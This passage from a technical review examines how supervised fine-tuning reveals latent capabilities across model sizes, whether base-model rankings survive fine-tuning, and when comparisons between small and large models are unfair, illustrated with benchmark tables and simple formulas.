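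*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that one curve for recovering the gap with a few trained parameters holds across model sizes. The curve measures the share of each model's own gap that is recovered, so it doesn't show whether small and large models have gaps of the same size. It could fit both a small model that recovers 95% of a 5-point gap and a large model that recovers 95% of a 50-point gap.

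### Long traces suit large models better

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested more sizes with more data. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models from 2024 on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. In one version, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces. In the other, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, including AIME 2024:

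| Student model | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% |

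In both families, short solutions work better for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces work better from 7 or 8 billion up. Similarly, the 0.5-billion Qwen model learned more from a 3-billion teacher than from a 72-billion one, while the 7-billion model learned more from the 72-billion one.

The table compares two kinds of SFT, so it doesn't measure the elicitation gap. But it shows that fine-tuning on long traces, the method behind most of the AIME gains in 2025 and 2026, can leave a small model scoring lower than it could with other data.

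Size may not be the direct cause. Li and colleagues found that long traces harmed a 1.5-billion model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, and they suggest that small models struggle because they know too little about the subject. Long traces also harmed small base models more than small instruction-tuned ones. After training on long traces, the tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". A small model can therefore learn the style of a reasoning trace, and lower its loss, without reasoning much better.

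Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either kind alone. On AIME 2024, it solved three problems after training on the mixture or on short solutions alone, and one after training on long traces alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which small models got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long-trace data, which fits the losses after 29 traces.

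### What happens with a million examples

Those experiments used thousands of examples at most. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2026) used 1.3 million general examples in *Scale or Reason?*, a revision of their paper *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025). In separate runs, they used 300,000 mathematics examples. They started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

One teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on, so the two training sets differed only in whether the answers included reasoning traces. The evaluation covered 18 benchmarks. Three other language models judged each final answer by its meaning and took a majority vote, so a correct answer could still be accepted if it was oddly worded.

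The table shows how many points traces added compared with short answers. "Open" means the model had to write its own answer. The open mathematics tests are GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME.

| Student size | Open maths, general training | Open maths, maths training | General multiple-choice, general training | Open general tasks, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +4.7 | −5.3 | −6.1 | −23.6 |
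| 1.5B | +19.6 | +3.2 | −0.2 | −12.5 |
| 3B | +15.5 | +12.0 | +3.6 | −11.2 |
| 7B | +21.3 | +14.0 | +5.2 | −6.1 |
| 14B | +21.1 | +14.9 | +8.1 | −1.6 |

With 1.3 million general examples, traces helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model on open mathematics almost as much as the 14-billion one. The two gains were also close when measured in odds, as traces multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.4 at 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.6 at 14 billion. At 0.5 billion, they multiplied the odds by only 1.3. With 300,000 mathematics examples, the benefit rose with each increase in model size.

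The last column shows that training on mathematics traces lowers scores on open general tasks mainly for small models. The 0.5-billion model scored 8.2% after this training, compared with 31.8% after training on short answers to the same mathematics questions, while the 14-billion model lost almost nothing. A recipe that consists only of mathematics traces could therefore lower a small model's score on a science test much more than a large model's.

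These figures cover only part of the elicitation gap, because training on short answers also changes a base model's score. The averages may also hide a size effect on AIME. GSM8K and MATH-500 are much easier, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model could raise its average by nearly 20 points without solving many AIME problems.

Small models also waste more of their tokens. At 0.5 billion parameters, traces for wrong answers were about twice as long as traces for right ones, compared with 1.5 times as long at 14 billion. The small models often explored dead ends or restated the problem. When Boizard and colleagues doubled the token limit from 16,384 to 32,768, scores on some mathematics tests rose. A limit that suits a large model may cut off a small model's answers more often.

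### The same comparison at equal cost

Traces are 5 to 20 times longer than short answers, and training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If traces are ten times as long, training a 3-billion-parameter model on them takes about as much compute as training a 30-billion-parameter model on the same number of short answers.

Comparing models by compute therefore changes the result. On open mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on traces scored 55.4%, slightly more than the 14-billion-parameter model trained on short answers. The small model uses less memory, but if its outputs are seven times as long, the low end of the range, it would need 3 × 7 = 21 units of computation per question, compared with 14 for the larger model.

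A 7-billion-parameter model trained on short answers did about as well on open-ended mathematics as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on traces (45.0% against 43.7%), though the smaller model took 1.6 times as much compute to train. On general multiple-choice tests, the 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter model trained on traces and took a fifth as much compute to train.

Boizard and colleagues plot accuracy against computation to find the Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other model beats on both. Models trained on short answers lie on or near it in most cases. According to the abstract, models trained on traces reach it only on open tasks and only from 7 billion parameters. This conflicts with the section on training computation, where they report that, at any size, no model trained on traces matched a short-answer model with the same training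 budget. The evidence for a threshold at 7 billion is stronger when computation is measured for running the models.

Training on short answers first and then on traces for only the last quarter of the examples captured most of the gain that a full set of traces gives on open mathematics. The general findings also held for Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained with a different teacher.

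### Does SFT help weaker models more?

In December 2025, Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reported that SFT "more reliably elicits reasoning capabilities in smaller or weaker" vision-language models, which take images as well as text. This sounds like the opposite of the 29-trace result, but the comparison is with reinforcement learning, not with the gains of larger models. They trained four models on about 50,000 examples with SFT, and on about 30,000 from the same source with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The scores are averages over four tests of mathematics with images:

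| Model | Before training | SFT gain | GRPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 4.7 | 5.3 |

SFT beat GRPO on the three weaker models and lost narrowly on the strongest. The weakest model, which is also the smallest, gained the least from SFT. The strongest model's gain may have been small because part of the training data came from its own solutions, and it could learn little from them.

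GRPO has trouble with weak models because it learns by comparing several answers to the same question. If a model is right with probability q, the chance that a group of m answers contains both right and wrong ones is

$$1 - q^m - (1-q)^m$$

When a model samples eight answers per question in reinforcement learning, the chance that at least one is right is 94% if the model is right 30% of the time, but 8% if it is right 1% of the time. The weaker model therefore gets no useful signal about correctness from most questions. SFT doesn't require the model to find a right answer itself, because every example comes with a solution. A small model's poor result after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence about what SFT could do for it.

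### The difference shrinks with more data

The results are more consistent when we sort them by the amount of training data. The Qwen3 rows use the gaps we calculated earlier from results reported by Ren and colleagues, the Nanbeige laboratory and Vollmer.

| SFT examples | Models compared | How the effect varied with size |
|---|---|---|
| 29 long traces | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Only 32B gained substantially |
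| 7,500 solutions | Qwen2.5 and Llama, 0.5B to 70B | Long traces beat short solutions only from 7B |
| 20,480 long traces | Qwen3 base, 8B and 14B | The 14B gap was larger by 15.6 points on AIME and 12.8 on GPQA-Diamond |
| 500,000 examples | Qwen3 base, 4B and 8B | The 8B gap was larger by about 5 points on AIME and smaller by 5 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond |
| 1.3 million pairs | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 14B | Traces added similar amounts on open maths from 1.5B up |

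A simple explanation is that small models need more examples to make the same progress. Suppose that after n examples a model has achieved n/(n + n₅₀) of its eventual gain, the same kind of curve as for trained parameters, where n₅₀ is now the number of examples that brings half the gain. Let n₅₀ be 30 for a large model and 3,000 for a small one. After 30 examples, the large model has half its gain and the small one has 1%. After 3,000, the large model has 99% and the small one has half, and after 300,000 both have at least 99%. Model size would therefore appear to matter a great deal in an experiment with a few dozen traces and hardly at all in one with hundreds of thousands.

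The table is not a controlled test of this idea, because the starting models, teachers and benchmarks all change from row to row. Model sizes also span a 21-fold range in the 29-trace experiment but differ by a factor of two or less within each Qwen3 pair. The best evidence from a single study is the contrast between the two training sets in *Scale or Reason?*, but those sets differ in subject as well as size. More data also doesn't remove every difference, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model gained little from traces even with 1.3 million examples.

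Trace length matters because a small model has to keep a long chain of steps on track to follow a long trace. Which base model is used matters at least as much as its size. Granite-4.1-8B-Base gained about half as much on AIME as Qwen3-8B-Base did from the same traces, and Nanbeige4-3B-Base finished ahead of Qwen3-8B-Base on all three 500,000-example datasets.

*Does Reasoning Require Scale?* gives a more extreme case. MobileLLM-R1, which has 950 million parameters and learned to reason through distillation, scores 15.5% on AIME. Two general-purpose base models, OLMo-2 with 1.48 billion parameters and SmolLM-2 with 1.7 billion, score 0.6% and 0.3%. Even according to the article, this comparison isn't quite fair. The scores show that a model under a billion parameters can solve some AIME problems, but not how much the two larger models would gain from the same training.

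The GPQA-Diamond result in the fourth row shows that prompted scores can exaggerate a difference between models as well as hide one. Qwen3-8B-Base led Qwen3-4B-Base by 11 points when prompted, but by 4 to 6 points after SFT, depending on the dataset. When prompted, the smaller model scored about as well as guessing, perhaps because it couldn't yet handle the lettered format. But all three comparisons use the same two prompted scores, so an error in either would affect all three.

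### Facts take up parameters

GPQA-Diamond scores might also depend more on model size than AIME scores do, because GPQA-Diamond needs more factual knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of the USA, and measured how much the models could store. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, even after they compressed each parameter to 8 bits. A 4-billion-parameter model can therefore hold up to 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte, and a 32-billion-parameter model can hold up to 8 gigabytes. If a fact takes 50 bits, the small model can store up to 160 million facts and the large one up to 1.28 billion.

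Reasoning habits use a model's capacity more efficiently than facts do. A million unrelated facts take about a million times the space of one, and each helps only with the questions that need it. A habit such as checking a result by substituting it back into the equation takes up space once and helps with thousands of problems. Given enough tokens, a model can also derive a formula it can't recall, but it can't derive the year an obscure treaty was signed.

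Some researchers have used this relation in reverse to estimate a closed model's size from the number of obscure facts it recalls. One estimate put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* criticises the method behind that figure and finds the estimates very inaccurate, but accepts the core idea.

For a four-option test such as GPQA-Diamond, we can separate knowledge from reasoning in a rough model. Let k be the share of questions for which the model knows the necessary facts, and s the chance that it then reasons correctly. If it guesses otherwise, its expected score is

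$$\text{score} = ks + \frac{1-ks}{4}$$

Suppose SFT raises s from 0.3 to 0.9 and does not change k. A small model with k = 0.6 goes from 38.5% to 65.5%, a gap of 27 points. A large model with k = 0.9 goes from 45% to 86%, a gap of about 40 points. With perfect reasoning (s = 1), the small model would still reach only 70%. On AIME, where the necessary facts are mostly school mathematics, k should be close to 1 for both models, and the gap would depend almost entirely on reasoning.

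The available pairs don't show a wider lead for the larger model on GPQA-Diamond than on AIME after SFT. They should if missing facts were the main limit at these sizes. After training on the same 20,480 traces, Qwen3-14B-Base leads Qwen3-8B-Base by 18.3 points on AIME 2024 and by 14.9 on GPQA-Diamond. After training on 500,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model leads the 4-billion-parameter one by about 5 points on both tests.

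Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking scores 82.2% on GPQA-Diamond after its full post-training. By the formula, k must be at least 0.76, so a 3-billion-parameter model can evidently hold most of the knowledge the test needs, or make up for what it lacks by ruling out options. The questions are hard, but many of them may depend on principles that textbooks repeat often, which a small model has room to store. Qwen3-8B's very low scores on SimpleQA Verified suggest that small models lack room for many rarer facts.

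On GPQA-Diamond, a shortage of stored facts probably limits small models mainly near the top of the score range. After light SFT, the Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters score between 45% and 63%, and better reasoning can still raise those scores considerably.

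## Does the order of base models change after fine-tuning?

Prompted scores are usually too low, but they could still rank base models correctly. If so, a developer could choose between models by prompting them, without fine-tuning each one. AIME is a poor test for this purpose because nine of the 13 base models in Vollmer's table solved none of the 60 problems, so their scores can't be used to rank them against each other.

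Where scores do differ, Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For n models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. The four base models that Ren and colleagues trained on 20,480 mathematics traces give a small example:

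| Base model | AIME 2024 rank, prompted → after SFT | GPQA-Diamond rank, prompted → after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 → 3 | 2 → 4 |
| Gemma3-27B | 4 → 4 | 4 → 2 |

On AIME, two models each move by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. On GPQA-Diamond, they add up to 8, and ρ is only 0.2. Granite led Qwen3-14B by 21.6 points on AIME when prompted and trailed it by 11.3 after SFT. With 30 problems, chance might explain the final deficit, but it is unlikely to explain the loss of such a large lead. The GPQA-Diamond result is less clear, because the three lower models score within 2 points of each other after SFT.

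### Twenty-three checkpoints of one pretraining run

*No Second Run* describes a larger test of this question, run in November 2026 by the developers of 801-30B-A3B. They saved copies of the model during pretraining, called checkpoints, and fine-tuned each one on the same data. That data has 6.33 billion tokens, with about 2 billion each for mathematics, science and code and 0.33 billion for following instructions. This is 0.05% of the 11.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining. They did not use reinforcement learning.

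The comparison covers 23 checkpoints in two groups. Early checkpoints follow instructions less well, so the first 13 got two passes through the SFT data and the other 10 got one. The rank correlation between the average prompted score and the average post-SFT score was 0.796 in the first group and 0.438 in the second.

Prompted scores also stalled for long stretches while post-SFT scores kept rising:

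| Pretraining tokens so far | Average prompted score | Average post-SFT score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 → 7.0 trillion | 60.96 → 60.76 | 65.34 → 66.83 |
| 8.1 → 11.5 trillion | 64.59 → 65.21 | 70.54 → 72.93 |

Someone watching only the prompted scores might have stopped the run at 4.1 trillion tokens, or changed a recipe that was still working.

However, the two averages come from different benchmarks. The prompted average covers 22 tests, including seven that measure common sense and general knowledge and have no counterpart among the 13 post-SFT tests. The post-SFT average includes harder tests, such as AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of tests, since a model could stop improving at common sense but continue to improve at mathematics, with or without SFT.

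The developers also fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. But the random variation between seeds is probably small. In both groups, ranking the checkpoints from most to least trained gives a correlation of 0.96 with the post-SFT ranking, and large random errors would have disrupted this order. Training time predicted the post-SFT ranking better than the prompted score did, though it doesn't help in choosing between models from different runs.

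Much of the 0.796 correlation also comes from the difference between early and late checkpoints. The last six checkpoints in the first group have prompted scores within 0.65 points of each other, and among those six the correlation is about −0.55. With only six checkpoints, this is weak evidence of a true reversal, but it shows that prompted scores were not useful for choosing among the best checkpoints.

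### Starting lower and ending higher

The order of two models can also depend on how much SFT data they get. To measure this, the 801-30B-A3B team fine-tuned different base models on the same data from one domain and tested them repeatedly during training. For most models, each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points, k. If b is the score at the first test, after an amount of data N₀, then reaching an amount N takes log₁₀(N/N₀) tenfold increases, and the score is

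$$s(N) = b + k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

To find the data needed for a target score s\*, set s(N\*) = s\*. This gives log₁₀(N\*/N₀) = (s\* − b)/k, and therefore

$$N^* = N_0 \cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$$

Suppose model A scores 40% after 1,000 examples and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while model B scores 30% and gains 10:

| SFT examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 40% |
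| 100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 55% | 60% |

A leads with fewer than 100,000 examples, and B leads with more. To reach 55%, A needs 1,000,000 examples and B needs about 316,000 (1,000 × 10^2.5).

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated number of examples. If B really gained 8 points per tenfold increase in examples, it would need 1.33 million, more than A. The straight line also can't continue past 100%, and it doesn't fit the early dip that Ren and colleagues found in several models. A first test during the dip gives a low b and a steep k, which would make a model that is only recovering seem to improve quickly with more examples.

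The team mainly compares against Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining. BFCL tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and SWE-bench Pro uses programming tasks from real software projects.

| Test | Base model | First score | Gain per tenfold increase | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 801-30B-A3B | 31.32% | 8.62 | 48.65% |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.04% | 3.33 | 46.26% |
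| SWE-bench Pro | 801-30B-A3B | 26.95% | 9.15 | 43.37% |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 5.03 | 8.76% |

On BFCL, 801-30B-A3B starts 8.7 points behind at step 55 and leads in every shared test from step 697 on. The formula, applied to the two first scores, predicts a crossing near step 2,450, well after the actual one, so the straight line is only a rough description. On SWE-bench Pro, 801-30B-A3B leads from the start and the gap widens.

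Part of this speed probably comes from 801-30B-A3B's pretraining data, which included 134 billion tokens of work by AI agents, much of it on programming tasks from real projects. The model was in effect training on the test task before SFT began, so we can't tell from a steep learning curve how much of the speed comes from that earlier training and how much from a more general ability to learn.

### Six base models after the same fine-tuning

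The team also fine-tuned its own model and five others on the full 6.33-billion-token mix. The scores below are percentages, and the averages before and after SFT again cover partly different tests.

| Base model | Average, prompted → after SFT | GPQA main set, prompted | GPQA-Diamond, after SFT | MATH-500, prompted | AIME 2026, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.7 → 83.8 | 55.6 | 75.8 | 83.0 | 87.6 |
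| 801-30B-A3B | 73.1 → 81.3 | 51.3 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 86.8 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 73.1 → 79.9 | 51.1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 81.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.5 → 78.8 | 42.2 | 66.5 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.2 → 78.3 | 33.3 | 66.0 | 76.6 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.7 → 63.5 | 35.3 | 53.3 | 36.2 | 45.7 |

The six models rank in the same order by average score before and after SFT. Two unrelated rankings of six models would match exactly only once in 720 times. But the second and third models were nearly tied before SFT, at 73.13% and 73.07%, so their order may have matched by luck.

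The rankings before and after fine-tuning agree less well within individual subjects. On GPQA, the last two models swap places and the correlation is 0.94. In mathematics, the correlation is 0.6, with 801-30B-A3B rising from fifth on MATH-500 to second on AIME 2026. This change of order in mathematics is not firmly established, because the two tests are different and four of the six models score within about 8 points of each other on AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems.

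Even when the order of the models stays the same, the gaps between their scores change. Nemotron-3-Nano led Qwen3-30B-A3B by 9 points on the prompted GPQA test and by half a point on GPQA-Diamond after SFT. A rank correlation can't show this change because it uses only the order of the scores.

### What four models can show

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) found that the order of base models in software engineering did not change after fine-tuning. The researchers first had base models fix real bugs without changing the models' weights. The prompt looked like the log of a programming session and began with three steps from a stronger model, and the base model continued from there. The researchers checked that those steps did not reveal the solution. They also fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples. They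 tested the models before and after fine-tuning on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks.

| Base model | Prompted pass@1 | Post-SFT pass@1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% | 12.2 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 11.6 |

The rank correlation is 1, but four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time. The last two models are also too close to separate, both before and after SFT, and counting them as tied raises the chance of a match to 1 in 12. We would learn little from ruling out a chance match, since nobody expects SFT to shuffle models at random. The open question is how often SFT reverses the order of fairly close models, and this group has only one close pair. Qin and colleagues treat the result only as a consistency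 check.

Here too, SFT changed the gaps between the models' scores. The two weakest models gained about four times as many points as the two strongest, and the gap between first and last shrank from 27 points to 19.

The study also reports prompted scores from the middle and end of three pretraining stages of an internal model. From middle to end, the average on conventional tests moved by at most 0.25 points, while the bug-fixing score rose by 2.2, 4.4 and 1.1 points. A stall in prompted scores can therefore come from the choice of tests in the average, and a better prompted test can sometimes detect the progress without any SFT.

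When prompted and post-SFT rankings disagree, there is some reason to trust the post-SFT ranking more. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems. The rankings differed when the models had no extra training, but agreed much better after every model had first trained on the task. That training used one example and then reinforcement learning at test time, but earlier work had found the same pattern with SFT. Some of the original disagreement probably came from differences in how familiar the models were with each task, which extra training evens out.

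### Predicting the result without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every candidate is expensive, so researchers have looked for measurements of a base model that predict how well it will perform after fine-tuning. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) found that base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with their scores on open-ended medical questions after post-training.

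In their alternative, called RuDE, the base model picks the better of two written answers. One answer meets every criterion on a list, and the other is about as long but fails a few. Picking an answer is easier for a base model than writing one. Across base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the correlation between RuDE scores and the finished models' scores was above 0.90 on tests of medical advice, legal and financial work, following instructions and creative writing.

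This correlation is between scores, not ranks, and models that differ so much in size are easier to tell apart than closely matched ones. The developers also post-trained their models differently. In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues trained three models with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B, which had a higher RuDE score than the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B, also performed better after this training.

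RuDE scores may also depend on format. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% when choosing between two answers, below the 50% expected from guessing. Unreadable answers are a likely cause, as with GPQA scores below 25%. None of the four subjects involves competition mathematics, so the method's success may not carry over to AIME.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) took on the harder problem of comparing models of the same size. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different pretraining data or objectives, then tried to predict which of two versions would do better after SFT. Their new measurements cut the prediction error by more than half. Perplexity, a common measurement that is low when a model predicts text well, tracks ability across models of very different sizes, but it may not reliably show which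 of two same-size models is better.

### Pretraining choices that help one score and hurt the other

Some pretraining decisions can push prompted and post-SFT scores in opposite directions. One is learning-rate decay, the usual practice of shrinking the training steps towards the end of pretraining. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1- and 8-billion-parameter models with and without decay. They then fine-tuned each model on the same SFT mixture, choosing the best SFT learning rate for each.

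The table compares the constant rate's results with the best results from any decay schedule. Lower loss and higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Prompted average, points | Post-SFT average, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The constant learning rate also gave the best post-SFT average in four further comparisons with more data or an extra training stage. It led by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the tests did not include AIME or GPQA-Diamond. But it led in all six comparisons, so decay can make a base model score higher when prompted and still leave it slightly worse after SFT.

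Yano and colleagues explain this by how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change. Suppose each parameter changes by an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance σ². In a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss, the first-order terms and the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

$$E[\Delta L] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

The sum is the sharpness, and doubling it doubles the damage from the same random change. Models trained with decay had two to three times the sharpness of those trained without it, and among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharper ones tended to score lower after SFT. SFT changes parameters in a chosen direction rather than at random, so the formula gives a reason to expect more damage in sharper models but doesn't predict how much.

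Longer pretraining can have a similar effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the prompted scores kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored 2 to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint and about the same as one with 1.5 trillion.

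Those checkpoints came from one run, so they differed in learning rate as well as training length. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, each with its own full decay schedule. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters, models with more pretraining lost more performance. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also hurt those models more, and at high enough learning rates the damage outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

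The problem did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. In the 801-30B-A3B run, post-SFT scores were still rising at 11.5 trillion tokens, or about 380 per parameter. If the ratio matters, small models are more at risk, because developers often train them on far more tokens per parameter than large ones. But three models are too few to establish a threshold.

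### When the post-SFT score misleads

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning (RL) after SFT, and the post-SFT score can also mispredict the post-RL score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (ICLR 2026), trained hundreds of models with SFT and then RL, and measured their average score on seven sets of math problems, including AIME, after each stage.

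The table shows the rank correlation between the final score and each of two measurements taken after SFT. The researchers varied the number of examples and passes through the data in the first two rows, and which examples they used in the last two.

| Starting model | What varied in SFT | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Amount of training | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Amount of training | 0.78 | 0.92 |
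| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1, the usual post-SFT score, is informative, but the model that scores highest after SFT may not be the best after reinforcement learning. Training on the SFT data for eight epochs instead of two gave a better pass@1 after SFT but a worse result after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised pass@1 quickly but left less room for later improvement.

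Pass@64 predicts better because reinforcement learning needs at least one correct attempt to reinforce. Suppose one model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the others, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. A second model solves each of 90 problems in 40% of its attempts and never solves the other 10, so its pass@1 is 36% and its pass@64 is about 90%. Reinforcement learning can train the second model to solve all 90 consistently, but the first model produces no correct attempts to reinforce beyond the 50 problems it already solves.

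When the amount of training varied, loss on reasoning examples kept out of SFT predicted the ranking about as well as pass@64, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. Extra passes through the data improved the post-SFT score but eventually raised this loss, a sign of overfitting. This loss can't be used to compare different SFT datasets, because the held-out examples would resemble some of them more than others.

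Kang and colleagues compared SFT recipes for the same model, not different base models, so their correlations don't directly show how often reinforcement learning would reverse the order of two base models. The models in the table had also already been instruction-tuned. But the study included one true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and its post-SFT score was an even less useful guide to the result after reinforcement learning. More SFT examples raised the score substantially but left that result almost unchanged, and repeated passes through the same examples made the result worse.

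## When is a comparison between a small and a large model unfair?

Let C be the score a model would reach under some fixed elicitation effort, such as a particular SFT recipe followed by a particular test protocol. Let S be the score a tester actually measured, and let u = C − S be the shortfall. Then S = C − u for every model, and the difference between models A and B is

$$S_A - S_B = (C_A - C_B) - (u_A - u_B)$$

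The first bracket is the difference under equal effort, and the second is the error from unequal effort. Shortfalls cancel out only when they are equal, as with elicitation gaps. Suppose a small model would reach 50% and a large one 60%. If the small model falls short by 5 points and the large one by 30, they score 45% and 30%, and the small model seems to lead by 15 points.

A shortfall can also be negative, either because a developer put in more effort than the fixed amount or because test questions leaked into the training data. C depends on the amount of effort we choose, so the difference in C between two models given equal effort can change with that amount, as it does when small models need more examples than large ones.

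### One pair of models, nine comparisons

The Nanbeige laboratory's fine-tuning runs let us work this out for a real pair. Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base each have three post-SFT scores on AIME 2024, one for each SFT dataset, so there are nine ways to pair them. The table, calculated from *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*, shows how many points the 8-billion-parameter model leads by in each case:

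| | 8B on Nemotron (37.9%) | 8B on Ring-Lite (50.0%) | 8B on OpenThoughts3 (60.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B on Nemotron (24.6%) | 13.3 | 25.4 | 35.8 |
| 4B on Ring-Lite (40.4%) | −2.5 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| 4B on OpenThoughts3 (52.9%) | −15.0 | −2.9 | 7.5 |

The larger model scores 7.5 to 13.3 points higher than the smaller one when both are trained on the same dataset. When the datasets differ, the gap ranges from 15 points in the smaller model's favor to 35.8 points in the larger model's favor.

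To see where the 15 points come from, take training on OpenThoughts3 as the fixed effort. The 4-billion-parameter model has had that training, so its shortfall is zero. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on Nemotron falls short by 60.4 − 37.9 = 22.5 points. The smaller model's lead is therefore

$$(52.9 - 60.4) - (0 - 22.5) = -7.5 + 22.5 = 15.0$$

A 15-point gap is four or five problems out of 30. The other two reversals are less than one problem each, so they are effectively ties. In the same pairing, the smaller model leads by 12.5 points on AIME 2025.

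On GPQA the reversal is much smaller. The 4-billion-parameter model's best score is 51.4%, after fine-tuning on Ring-Lite, and the 8-billion-parameter model's worst is 48.9%, after fine-tuning on Nemotron. The 2.5-point difference, about five questions if the test was GPQA-Diamond, is well within the margin of error. Unequal training can distort the comparison less on GPQA than on AIME, because the choice of dataset affects GPQA scores less.

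The 35.8-point win is as misleading as the 15-point defeat, but the problem is harder to notice because most readers would expect the larger model to win.

Anyone who takes two models' scores from different developers' reports may be making such a mismatched comparison unintentionally. Post-training can matter even more than it does in that example. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes two models that both started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The one trained with Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 6.87% on AIME 2024, while VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4% on AIME 2025. The exams are from different years, but that can explain only a small part of the 67-point difference.

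### Training on the test task

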